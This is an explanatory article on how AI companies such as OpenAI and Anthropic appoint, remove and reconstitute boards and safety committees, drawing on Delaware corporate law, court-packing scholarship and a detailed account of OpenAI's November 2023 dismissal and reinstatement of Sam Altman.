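# How AI companies rebuild their boards and safety committees after governance conflicts

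## How AI companies' boards and safety committees are appointed and removed

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. At several AI companies, it is also the last internal check on the executives who decide what to build and when to release it, and some boards delegate part of this oversight to a safety committee. When directors and executives clash over how a board or committee has used its powers, the company often reconstitutes that body, which means changing its members, number of seats or powers. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and three of the four soon left the board. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon have dissolved or replaced advisory boards. Outside the AI industry, Boeing rebuilt its board's oversight of safety after two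 crashes of the 737 MAX.

### What a board does

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do. In a sizable company, the board directs the executives, whom the law calls officers. The officers hire staff, sign contracts and ship products, while the directors meet periodically and decide by majority vote.

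In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and does not manage the organisation (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among the board's most important tasks, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is uncontroversial.

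OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general, give the board the usual powers. The board elects the officers every year and can remove any of them with or without cause. The president, who is the chief executive, supervises the business "subject to control of the Board". The board reviews the president's pay, and it either authorises contracts itself or names the people who may. The corporation's members, who at OpenAI were the same people as the directors, vote on any merger, dissolution or sale of nearly all the assets.

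Each director also had a right to examine the books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. That right is limited in practice because a director has to know what to ask for. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, and most boards learn about the company largely from the people they supervise. Tasha McCauley, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in the same trial, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

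### Three ways to fill a seat

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason, although they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have forced directors out by shrinking the board. Because votes go with shares, a founder with enough voting stock can fill the board alone, as in the familiar example of Meta. A week before Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, contrasted OpenAI favourably with a company "entirely controlled by one human being". The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* interpreted this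 as a reference to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so someone else has to choose. In most American nonprofits the sitting directors do it, which makes the board self-perpetuating. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws reached this result by making the directors the corporation's only members and giving the members the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them and set their number. A majority could therefore expel a colleague, which directors of a stock company cannot do. They could do it fast, too: the members could act by written consent, with no meeting and no notice, once enough of them had signed to carry the vote. The Economist counted three directors in 2016, eight in 2019 and six by November 2023, and described the board as "answerable only to itself" throughout. (The 2016 text allowed at most seven directors, so OpenAI had presumably amended it by 2019, and other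 clauses may have changed as well.)

An outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of stock in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. When a company's charter gives one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to elect directors willing to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, elect their own successors.

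### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company that OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled since October 2025, are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies with shareholders and boards, but their directors have a broader duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit stated in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

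The balancing duty is loose. A director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public have no claim on the directors, even if the stated benefit is meant to help them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In October 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at its stock-market flotation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. A listing therefore allows much smaller shareholders to sue. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

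Anthropic wrote that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders, and it gave this as its reason for adding the trust. Not For Private Gain, a campaign letter to the attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring plans, went further. It argued that OpenAI's older structure carried an enforceable obligation to put the charitable mission first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would by default have no duty to place that mission above investors' interests.

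### Board committees and advisory panels

A Delaware board can delegate nearly all of its authority over the business to a committee of one or more directors, as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. The committee cannot amend the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote, but its decisions within its mandate bind the executives just as the full board's would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model, is a committee of this kind. OpenAI's *Our structure* places it under the board of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with oversight of safety and security across the whole group.

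An advisory panel can include eminent outsiders without having the power to make decisions. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws distinguished advisory committees from board committees. Advisory committees could include people who were not directors, but they could only make recommendations and help carry out decisions under the board's supervision. Board committees had to keep minutes of each meeting and file them with the corporate records, while advisory committees could choose whether to keep minutes, which can make a dispute harder to reconstruct later. A body's authority depends on the resolution or charter that set it up, and its title can be misleading because companies have called purely advisory groups "boards" and "councils".

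A majority of the directors creates a board committee and chooses its members, and under OpenAI's bylaws a majority could also decide how to remove them. Even if the committee has real decision rights, a board that dislikes its decisions can change the committee's membership or mandate at the next meeting, unless something the board can't override, such as an agreement with a regulator, prevents the change.

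### Directors' duties and who enforces them

A director is a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning defines as someone who holds power for another's benefit. Directors therefore owe the corporation a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware law deals with conflicts of interest mostly through disclosure. A contract between the company and one of its directors can stand if the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved it in good faith, or if the terms were fair. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* identifies Section 141(a) of the corporation law as the statutory basis of the business judgment presumption. Under this presumption, judges reviewing ordinary decisions assume that directors acted carefully and honestly until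 a plaintiff shows otherwise.

In a nonprofit, these duties are owed to the organisation and its charitable purpose. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), few parties could enforce them at OpenAI. The nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue. The chief enforcer is the Delaware attorney general, who can act to protect charitable assets and to make directors perform their duties. California's attorney general may have authority over the assets in that state, where OpenAI does much of its business, but only Delaware has authority over questions about who sits on the board. The federal tax authority checks that a charity is pursuing a valid exempt purpose, but gives little weight to whether that purpose is the original one.

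An ousted OpenAI director may well be unable to sue her former colleagues on the charity's behalf. Delaware lets only a charity's members bring such a suit, and under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws a director's membership ended when her directorship did. A court or the attorney general could authorise another private party to sue, but Aprill and colleagues call this rare. They also expected little from public enforcers, given depleted budgets and Delaware's tendency not to intervene. This was at least partly too pessimistic, since in October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that set conditions for not objecting to its restructuring.

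### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders and backers pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account only about $130 million arrived. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept control because it owned the general partner, the entity that runs a limited partnership. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. Microsoft's licence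 covered only technology from before that point. WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* reported that Microsoft's commitment still grew to $13 billion, with no seat on the board. Aprill and colleagues put its holding at 49% of a further subsidiary, OpenAI LLC. In that company's operating agreement, investors were advised to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors and directors were not entirely separate, since Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested, was on the board in 2019.

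### The trouble with replacing directors

All of these arrangements include a way to replace directors. They need one because directors can miss warnings, acquire conflicts of interest or come to depend on the chief executive they are supposed to judge. Courts defer to directors' decisions and few people have standing to sue, so replacing directors is the normal remedy when a board fails.

People who want compliant directors can use the same vote to remove a board that is doing its job as people who want stricter directors use to remove a weak one, and in most cases neither group has to give a reason. Whoever sets the number of seats can also add friendly directors until the critics are a minority, without voting anyone out. OpenAI's bylaws barred cutting seats to end a director's term early, but they did not bar adding seats, up to the maximum of seven. A resignation under pressure leaves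 even less of a record, because a director only has to give written notice.

Replacing a nonprofit's directors is a faster and less visible way to escape its board's control than rewriting its charitable purpose or dissolving it. Aprill and colleagues explain that a nonprofit making either of those changes must follow set procedures, which typically include notifying charity regulators. Under OpenAI's bylaws, new directors needed only the votes of the existing ones. Replacing directors leaves the mission, the duties and the power to dismiss the chief executive unchanged on paper, but whether anyone acts on them depends on the people who now hold the seats. In January 2024, when OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the company, Aprill and colleagues thought it unclear whether its reconstituted board could, or would want to, advance the charity's purposes.

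## How to tell court-packing from repair

A government that keeps losing in court can change the judges, which legal scholars call court-packing. Executives who keep losing board votes can similarly try to change the directors. Scholars disagree about how to define court-packing, mainly over whether a critic has to show what the people behind the change intended. Intent is also hard to show when a company changes its board, because critics can usually see who left and who arrived but seldom know why.

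### Two definitions of court-packing

*Court-Packing* (Braver, 2020) defines court-packing as manipulating the number of seats on the US Supreme Court primarily to change its ideological balance. Congress has changed that number seven times, and *The History and Legitimacy of Court Expansion* (Keck, 2020) describes proposals to alter the Court's size and powers as a recurring feature of its history. Braver argues, however, that three of the seven changes had an administrative cause. Supreme Court justices used to travel to hear cases in regional circuit courts, so when Congress created a circuit for newly admitted states, it also needed another justice. The Court therefore grew from six to seven seats in 1807, to nine in 1837 and to ten in 1863. The president's party gained appointments each time, but it could not add seats whenever it disliked a ruling. In 1807 the House approved the new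 seat by 82 votes to 7, and six of the seven opponents belonged to President Jefferson's own party.

Braver counts the other four changes as attempts at packing. In 1801 the outgoing Federalists cut the Court from six seats to five to deny Jefferson an appointment, and Jefferson's party restored the seat a year later. In 1866 Republicans in Congress cut it from ten to seven to deny appointments to President Andrew Johnson, then raised it to nine in 1869, after winning the presidency.

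Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, define court-packing as deliberately changing the membership of an existing court in an irregular way that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. "Irregular" means contrary to constitutional norms, including unwritten ones. A president who fills a seat after a judge dies is not packing the court, even if the appointment reverses the majority. The motive and the new judges' later conduct are irrelevant, so a leader who adds judges has still packed the court if they then rule against him.

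Kosař and Šipulová sort court-packing methods into three strategies. Expanding a court adds judges, which dilutes the votes of those already there. Emptying it reduces the number of judges, sometimes temporarily, for example by blocking appointments or forcing a judge to take leave. Swapping replaces sitting judges with more loyal ones, by methods that range from lowering the retirement age to offering a judge an attractive job elsewhere, a "golden parachute" that can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary career move.

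Even a small change to a court's membership can matter. Suppose a government has five sympathetic judges out of thirteen and adds two more. It now has seven out of fifteen, still a minority, but if the court needs a supermajority to strike down a law, those seven can prevent it. A government can also target only the chamber that hears the cases it cares about. A small change can also matter at a company where a committee of three or four directors decides whether a product is safe to release.

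Both definitions concern only membership. Kosař and Šipulová use the wider term "court-curbing" for measures such as cutting a court's budget or narrowing its jurisdiction, and Braver considers these less dangerous than packing because a later government can reverse them. The distinction is less useful in a company, because a board can pack a committee and curb its powers at the same time.

### Roosevelt, Menem, Orbán and Kaczyński

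In 1937, after the Supreme Court had ruled against parts of his New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding one justice for each sitting justice who was over seventy, had served at least ten years and declined to retire. Six justices were over seventy, so the Court could have grown from nine to fifteen. If all six newcomers supported him, he would have needed only two of the nine sitting justices for a majority. Roosevelt argued that the Court was inefficient, a claim the Court quickly rebutted. Although his party controlled Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the bill. Balkinization's *Some Notes on Court Packing Then and Now* (2017) quotes the committee's reasoning that no branch of government should be able to "overawe or subjugate the others". By the end of 1941, deaths and retirements had let Roosevelt nominate seven of the nine justices anyway, which Kosař and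 Šipulová do not count as packing.

In Argentina, President Carlos Menem increased the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990. The four simultaneous appointments, plus one sympathetic judge from the original five, gave him a majority. Argentines called it the *mayoría automática* (automatic majority) because it ruled for him so reliably. Menem asked why he should be the only president without a Supreme Court of his own. His predecessors had indeed changed the court's size, to seven seats in 1958 and back to five in 1966. It returned to five again in 2006.

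Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary combined two methods. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen, but the four new seats were far from a majority, and Orbán needed several years to gain full control. In 2012 the government also lowered the retirement age for all judges from seventy to sixty-two, which freed 274 posts, mostly in the higher courts. The European Union's Court of Justice found that this broke EU law, but the judges had already gone.

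The Polish case of 2015 is harder to judge because both sides broke the rules. The governing Civic Platform party chose five judges for the fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal before an election it went on to lose. It was entitled to fill three of the seats, but the other two would fall vacant only after the election, so they belonged to the next parliament. President Andrzej Duda, who sided with the winners, refused to appoint any of the five, and the new majority under Jarosław Kaczyński's Law and Justice party filled all five seats itself, though it was entitled to only two. After another judge resigned in January 2017, the party appointed its eighth member of the tribunal, which gave it a majority.

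### Executive aggrandizement

Court-packing is often one step in a longer process that *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. Unlike in a coup, these leaders stay in office. They make the changes through legal channels such as referendums and ordinary legislation, so they can present each one as the will of the voters.

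Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional amendments, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Other laws exposed journalists to prosecution and let the authorities block websites. Some of these measures also weakened military and civilian elites with poor democratic records, so even critics saw what Bermeo quotes as "a democratizing edge".

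A company can go through something similar without anyone breaking its bylaws. A director resigns, the board adds two seats, a committee gets a new charter, and a safety team starts reporting to a different executive. Each change may have an ordinary explanation. Readers need a chronology of several years to see whether the changes all shift power in the same direction, so a history of OpenAI's board has to continue past the appointment of new directors in November 2023.

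### When changing a court is legitimate

Almost everyone accepts that removing judges is sometimes justified. After the fall of communism, new governments in central and eastern Europe removed judges who had helped the old regimes violate people's rights, and scholars mostly complained that the governments had removed too few. Albania dismissed five of its nine Constitutional Court judges under an anti-corruption programme, and three more resigned. One of the dismissed judges took her case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

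Kosař and Šipulová require both the reason for changing a court and the way a government carries out the change to be acceptable. They accept five reasons, with stricter conditions for those that governments can most easily abuse. A transition to democracy needs no further justification, provided the government acts soon after it. Widespread corruption also gives a government broad freedom to make changes. If the aim is to undo earlier packing, the response must be proportionate to the original abuse. The other two reasons are that a court is unrepresentative or that it is inefficient. Any government can make either claim about any court, so Kosař and Šipulová require support from several parties, a referendum or the backing of independent experts. Some methods, such as threats of violence and abusive prosecutions, are never acceptable.

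The Polish case shows how the proportionality condition works. Civic Platform had filled two seats that were not its to fill. Law and Justice could have corrected this by refilling those two and leaving the other three alone. Instead it took all five, which created a new abuse for a later government to correct.

Timing also separates ordinary reform from packing. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from thirteen judges to thirty-three between 2003 and 2020, but the appointments were spread across several presidents and justice ministers and needed the chief justice's consent. Britain introduced a retirement age of seventy-five for judges in 1959 but applied it only to new appointees. In both cases, the people who made the change could expect little help from it in their own disputes.

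Other scholars draw the line elsewhere. Weill (2021), in *Court Packing as an Antidote*, argues that packing is an American constitutional check on a party that has abused its power to appoint. Braver fears that each party would answer the other's new seats with more of its own until the public stopped respecting the Court. Rosalind Dixon's essay in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective* gives weight to the stated purpose and to whether reformers considered milder options such as term limits.

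The five reasons apply fairly well to boards. Directors can have conflicts of interest serious enough to resemble corruption, and a company may have to undo an earlier purge. But a company that says it wants a larger board, or more experienced directors, is giving reasons similar to those Kosař and Šipulová trust least. The claim may well be true, but it is more convincing if someone outside the winning side, such as the departing directors or a regulator, has agreed to the new members.

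### When a board adds seats to protect itself

Delaware's courts have dealt with the corporate equivalent of Roosevelt's plan. In 1987, Atlas Corporation had seven directors, and its charter allowed up to fifteen. Blasius Industries, a shareholder with about 9%, wanted Atlas to sell assets and pay the proceeds to shareholders. It asked the other shareholders to enlarge the board to fifteen and elect its eight candidates to the new seats, which would have given it a majority of one. The Atlas directors promptly added two seats and filled them themselves. That left six seats for Blasius to win, too few for a majority.

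In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), the Court of Chancery accepted that the directors believed in good faith that Blasius's plan would damage the company, but it still cancelled the two appointments. Directors may disagree with shareholders about strategy, but they may not decide for them who the directors should be. Debevoise's *Delaware Clarifies Standard for Reviewing Board* (2023) explains that a board acting primarily to interfere with a contested election has to show a "compelling justification". *Delaware Supreme Court Examines Interplay of Schnell "Inequitable Purposes" Doctrine*, by Reder and Arnold, quotes the underlying principle that the shareholders' vote makes directors' power legitimate.

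Delaware's Supreme Court restated the test in *Coster v. UIP* (2023), a case about a real estate services company. According to O'Connell (2023), two men each owned half of the company until one died and his shares passed to his wife, Marion Coster. She and the surviving founder could not agree on a price for her shares or on new directors, so she asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board then sold new stock to a long-serving employee. The sale diluted her half, broke the deadlock and removed the grounds for a custodian (Youngwood, Waldman and Blake, 2023, *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights*).

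The Supreme Court upheld the sale. It folded the *Blasius* test into one from *Unocal* (1985), which courts had developed for boards resisting takeovers. Under the combined test, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review*, a court first decides whether the board faced a threat to an important corporate interest. The threat must be "real and not pretextual", and the directors must not be acting selfishly or disloyally. If the board passes, the court then considers whether its response was reasonable. The law firm Morris James explains that the board may do only what is necessary to counter the threat, and may not deprive stockholders of their vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

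The two cases show that a quick verdict can be wrong. The Atlas directors lost even though their motives were honest. The judges sided with the UIP directors, who had diluted an opponent's vote, because they accepted that a custodian with broad powers could have destroyed the business.

Timing also matters, because a board that writes its rules before a dispute is less likely to be aiming them at a particular opponent. Potter Anderson's *2023 Year in Review* describes a company, AIM, that tightened its rules for nominating directors after one attempt to nominate a rival candidate and under the threat of another. The Court of Chancery applied the stricter *Coster* review because AIM had not acted on a "clear day", meaning before any dispute was in sight.

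None of this protects the directors of a self-perpetuating nonprofit such as OpenAI's, because *Blasius* and *Coster* defend the votes of stockholders.

### Can new directors investigate their colleagues?

After a scandal, a board often hands the investigation to directors who joined later. They have no past decisions to defend, but a 2003 ruling, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, shows why they may still not be independent.

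Shareholders of the software company Oracle alleged that its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors had sold stock early in 2001 knowing that results would disappoint. The board set up a special committee of two Stanford professors, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Both had become directors after the share sales. After a long investigation with outside lawyers, they found no case worth pursuing and asked the Court of Chancery to dismiss the suit.

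The court refused because the two men had not proved their independence, and in this kind of case the burden of proof is on the committee. One of the directors under investigation was a fellow Stanford professor who had once taught Grundfest. Another was a Stanford graduate and a generous donor to the university, and Ellison had been discussing large gifts to it. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine reasoned that people find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of wrongdoing, and that a court should not assume they can put such ties aside. He did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith or depended on anyone for their income.

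The defendants later won the case on the merits, so the committee may well have been right, but shareholders still had good reason not to rely on its conclusion alone. OpenAI's new board also used a special committee to oversee the review of Altman's dismissal. The same doubt applies to any such committee, because a recently appointed director can owe their seat to the people under investigation.

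### Board co-option

Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured this kind of dependence in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). Their measure is simple:

Co-option = directors who joined after the current chief executive took office ÷ all directors

If six of ten directors arrived after the chief executive did, co-option is 0.6. A second version weights directors by their years on the board, since longer-serving directors probably have more influence.

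Coles and colleagues used data on American public companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. They also earned more, but their pay was not correspondingly more sensitive to results, and their companies invested more. The researchers interpret all this as a sign of weaker supervision.

The study also tested the usual remedy, appointing more independent directors. A director with no job at the company and no financial tie to it can still owe the seat to the chief executive. Suppose eight of a board's ten directors are formally independent, but only two of those eight joined before the chief executive took office. The board is 80% independent by the conventional measure, but only 20% of its directors are both independent and not co-opted. The second measure predicted the quality of board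 supervision better than the first.

This evidence has limits when applied to a single company. Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, because directors retire and are replaced, and successful chief executives tend to stay longer. The measure is also based on when directors joined, not who proposed them, so a director whom the chief executive's critics insisted on would count as co-opted. The sample consisted of publicly traded companies with elected boards, unlike the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. High co-option is a reason to look at how directors got their seats, but it doesn't show whether they will stand up to the chief executive.

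### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts decide cases according to law, and judges have secure posts so that they can rule against the government. Directors run a business or oversee its executives, and shareholders are entitled to assess their judgment. Shareholders who replace a board because it approved a bad merger are using their votes as intended, whereas most lawyers would call it an attack on the courts if a government replaced judges for deciding a case badly.

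Kosař and Šipulová's definition is therefore too narrow for companies. It requires an irregular change, and most changes to a board follow the bylaws exactly. Taken literally, it would exclude nearly every case in the chapters that follow. Braver's definition is hard to apply because it depends on a purpose that outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove.

A change to an ordinary board is also easier to undo than a change to a court, because shareholders can usually vote again within a year, while American federal judges serve for life. A self-perpetuating board is more like a court, since no later election will correct a mistake.

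The comparison with courts is most useful for a body whose main job is to refuse things. A safety committee that can delay a model's release is rather like a judge, since it applies a standard to a decision that someone else badly wants to make. If executives who lost an argument with the committee then influence who sits on it, their influence is suspect for the same reason as a president's choice of judges to hear his own cases. The comparison is weaker for a board that shareholders elect and weaker still for an advisory panel.

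A board's failure can justify replacing it without justifying the choice of replacements. Directors can misuse their powers, or use them so clumsily that they have to leave, and their successors may still be people who would never refuse the chief executive anything.

### Six questions for every case

The six questions below draw on the cases and scholarship above, but the set is this reference's own.

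1. **What triggered the change?** A documented failure, such as a conflict of interest or a missed safety problem, points towards repair. If the change follows soon after the body refused the executives something, they need a better explanation than a general wish for more experience. Under *Coster*, the threat has to be real, and the remedy may go no further than the threat requires.

2. **Who chose the new members?** Menem's four appointments and the research on co-option both make this central. It matters whether the chief executive proposed the new directors, could veto them or had no part in the choice, and whether the departing members or anyone outside the dispute agreed to them.

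3. **What powers does the body have?** New members can be excellent and still have nothing to decide. The test is whether the body can stop or delay a decision by itself, or can only recommend, and whether its powers grew or shrank when its membership changed.

4. **What information reaches it?** This question comes from a difference between courts and boards. In court, two opposing sides each have an incentive to bring out what the other would prefer to hide. A board has no such opposing side, so it needs its own access to staff, documents and outside experts. The Oracle committee had all of these and failed for other reasons.

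5. **How secure are its members?** Hungary removed judges by changing their retirement age, and Polish judges spent months on forced leave. Directors have much less protection to begin with. The relevant facts are who can remove them, whether that person has to give a reason, and whether they depend on the company for income or future work.

6. **What record does it leave?** Courts publish their reasons, and the Supreme Court could answer Roosevelt's charge of inefficiency because its workload was on record. Boards meet in private. Minutes, published findings and reports to a regulator allow outsiders to check whether a body has ever refused anything, and shareholders may need them to sue directors who neglected safety, as Boeing's did.

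Bylaws, charters and company announcements usually show what powers a body has and how its members can lose their seats. The reasons for a change, and what directors knew at the time, tend to emerge only later, through testimony or leaks. An early judgment of a new board therefore depends mostly on who chose its members and what they can refuse.

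## OpenAI in November 2023: the board that was replaced

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Late the following Tuesday, the same board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The directors explained little at the time. Most of the detail came out later, in interviews and in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where nearly all the main participants testified.

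### A board that could not fill its empty seats

Three directors left during 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on anyone to replace them. Three of the six worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. D'Angelo had a possible conflict of interest because Quora ran a chatbot, which competed with OpenAI's according to Neuron Makers, an anonymous online book.

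If OpenAI still used the voting rules of its 2016 bylaws, a contested appointment needed four votes out of six, so any three directors could block it. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argued that the deadlock lasted because each new director would also vote on the next one, so a side that won one appointment could win them all. Gwern thought Altman could break the deadlock by getting rid of Toner. That would leave five directors, and Altman and Brockman would need only one ally for a majority. Gwern was an outsider guessing at motives, but the arithmetic is right. Sutskever also later testified that he had for a time been willing to see Toner go.

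The occasion was a paper that Toner co-published in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favourably than OpenAI's. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and close to obviously inappropriate for a director (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, hosted on the forum LessWrong). He said he had talked to Altman about whether she should leave, and had supported her leaving "at least at one point".

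Toner described the same weeks differently in a podcast interview, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports. She said that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, and that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. If she is right, Altman tried to change the board's membership before the board moved against him, and the directors dismissed him partly to stop him from packing the board. Nobody has settled the point in public, and Altman disputes the general charge that he deceived the directors.

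### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had doubts about Altman long before the paper appeared. At the trial in May 2026, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. So he must already have been considering Altman's removal when he told Altman that he supported removing Toner.

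In 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then to the other two independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing message, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected him to "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

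The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also accused Altman of misrepresenting the executive Jason Kwon's view on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever never asked Kwon either, and by 2025 he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He told the lawyers that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

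If the directors believed Altman would manipulate them, they had good reason to keep their discussions from him. But the secrecy also limited how much they could check, because he might have heard about any questions they asked other executives.

### Five days

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and named Murati interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported. The directors also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley formed the majority, and without Sutskever the vote would have been tied.

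Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she later testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would collapse. When Altman texted her during his absence to ask which way things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (trial evidence quoted in Fortune, 2026). An automated digest of the evidence, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes her as privately supporting the board's original decision while discussing a possible return with Altman. The digest is a weak source, and its description is hard to reconcile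 with her own account.

The executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible for a charity, because its directors owe their duties to its purpose and not to the survival of a subsidiary. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Toner told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview summarised by Fortune (2023), that an OpenAI lawyer had said she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, because Altman's dismissal might bring the company down.

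McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." The remaining directors also met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was not excited by the idea, and the merger did not go ahead.

Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. Almost all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. One count gives 738 signatures from about 770 employees, while the digest of the Murati evidence gives more than 750. On Monday, 20 November, Sutskever changed sides. He wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the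 dismissal and threatened to leave too unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

### What each side gave up

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, 21 November. On Wednesday, Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the*, still described the seats of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as under negotiation, but none of the three returned to the board.

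| Director | Position | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned to his job without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Returned to the company without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher, Georgetown University | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Left the board |
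| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Stayed |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Joined as chair |
| Larry Summers | Economist, former US Treasury Secretary | Joined |

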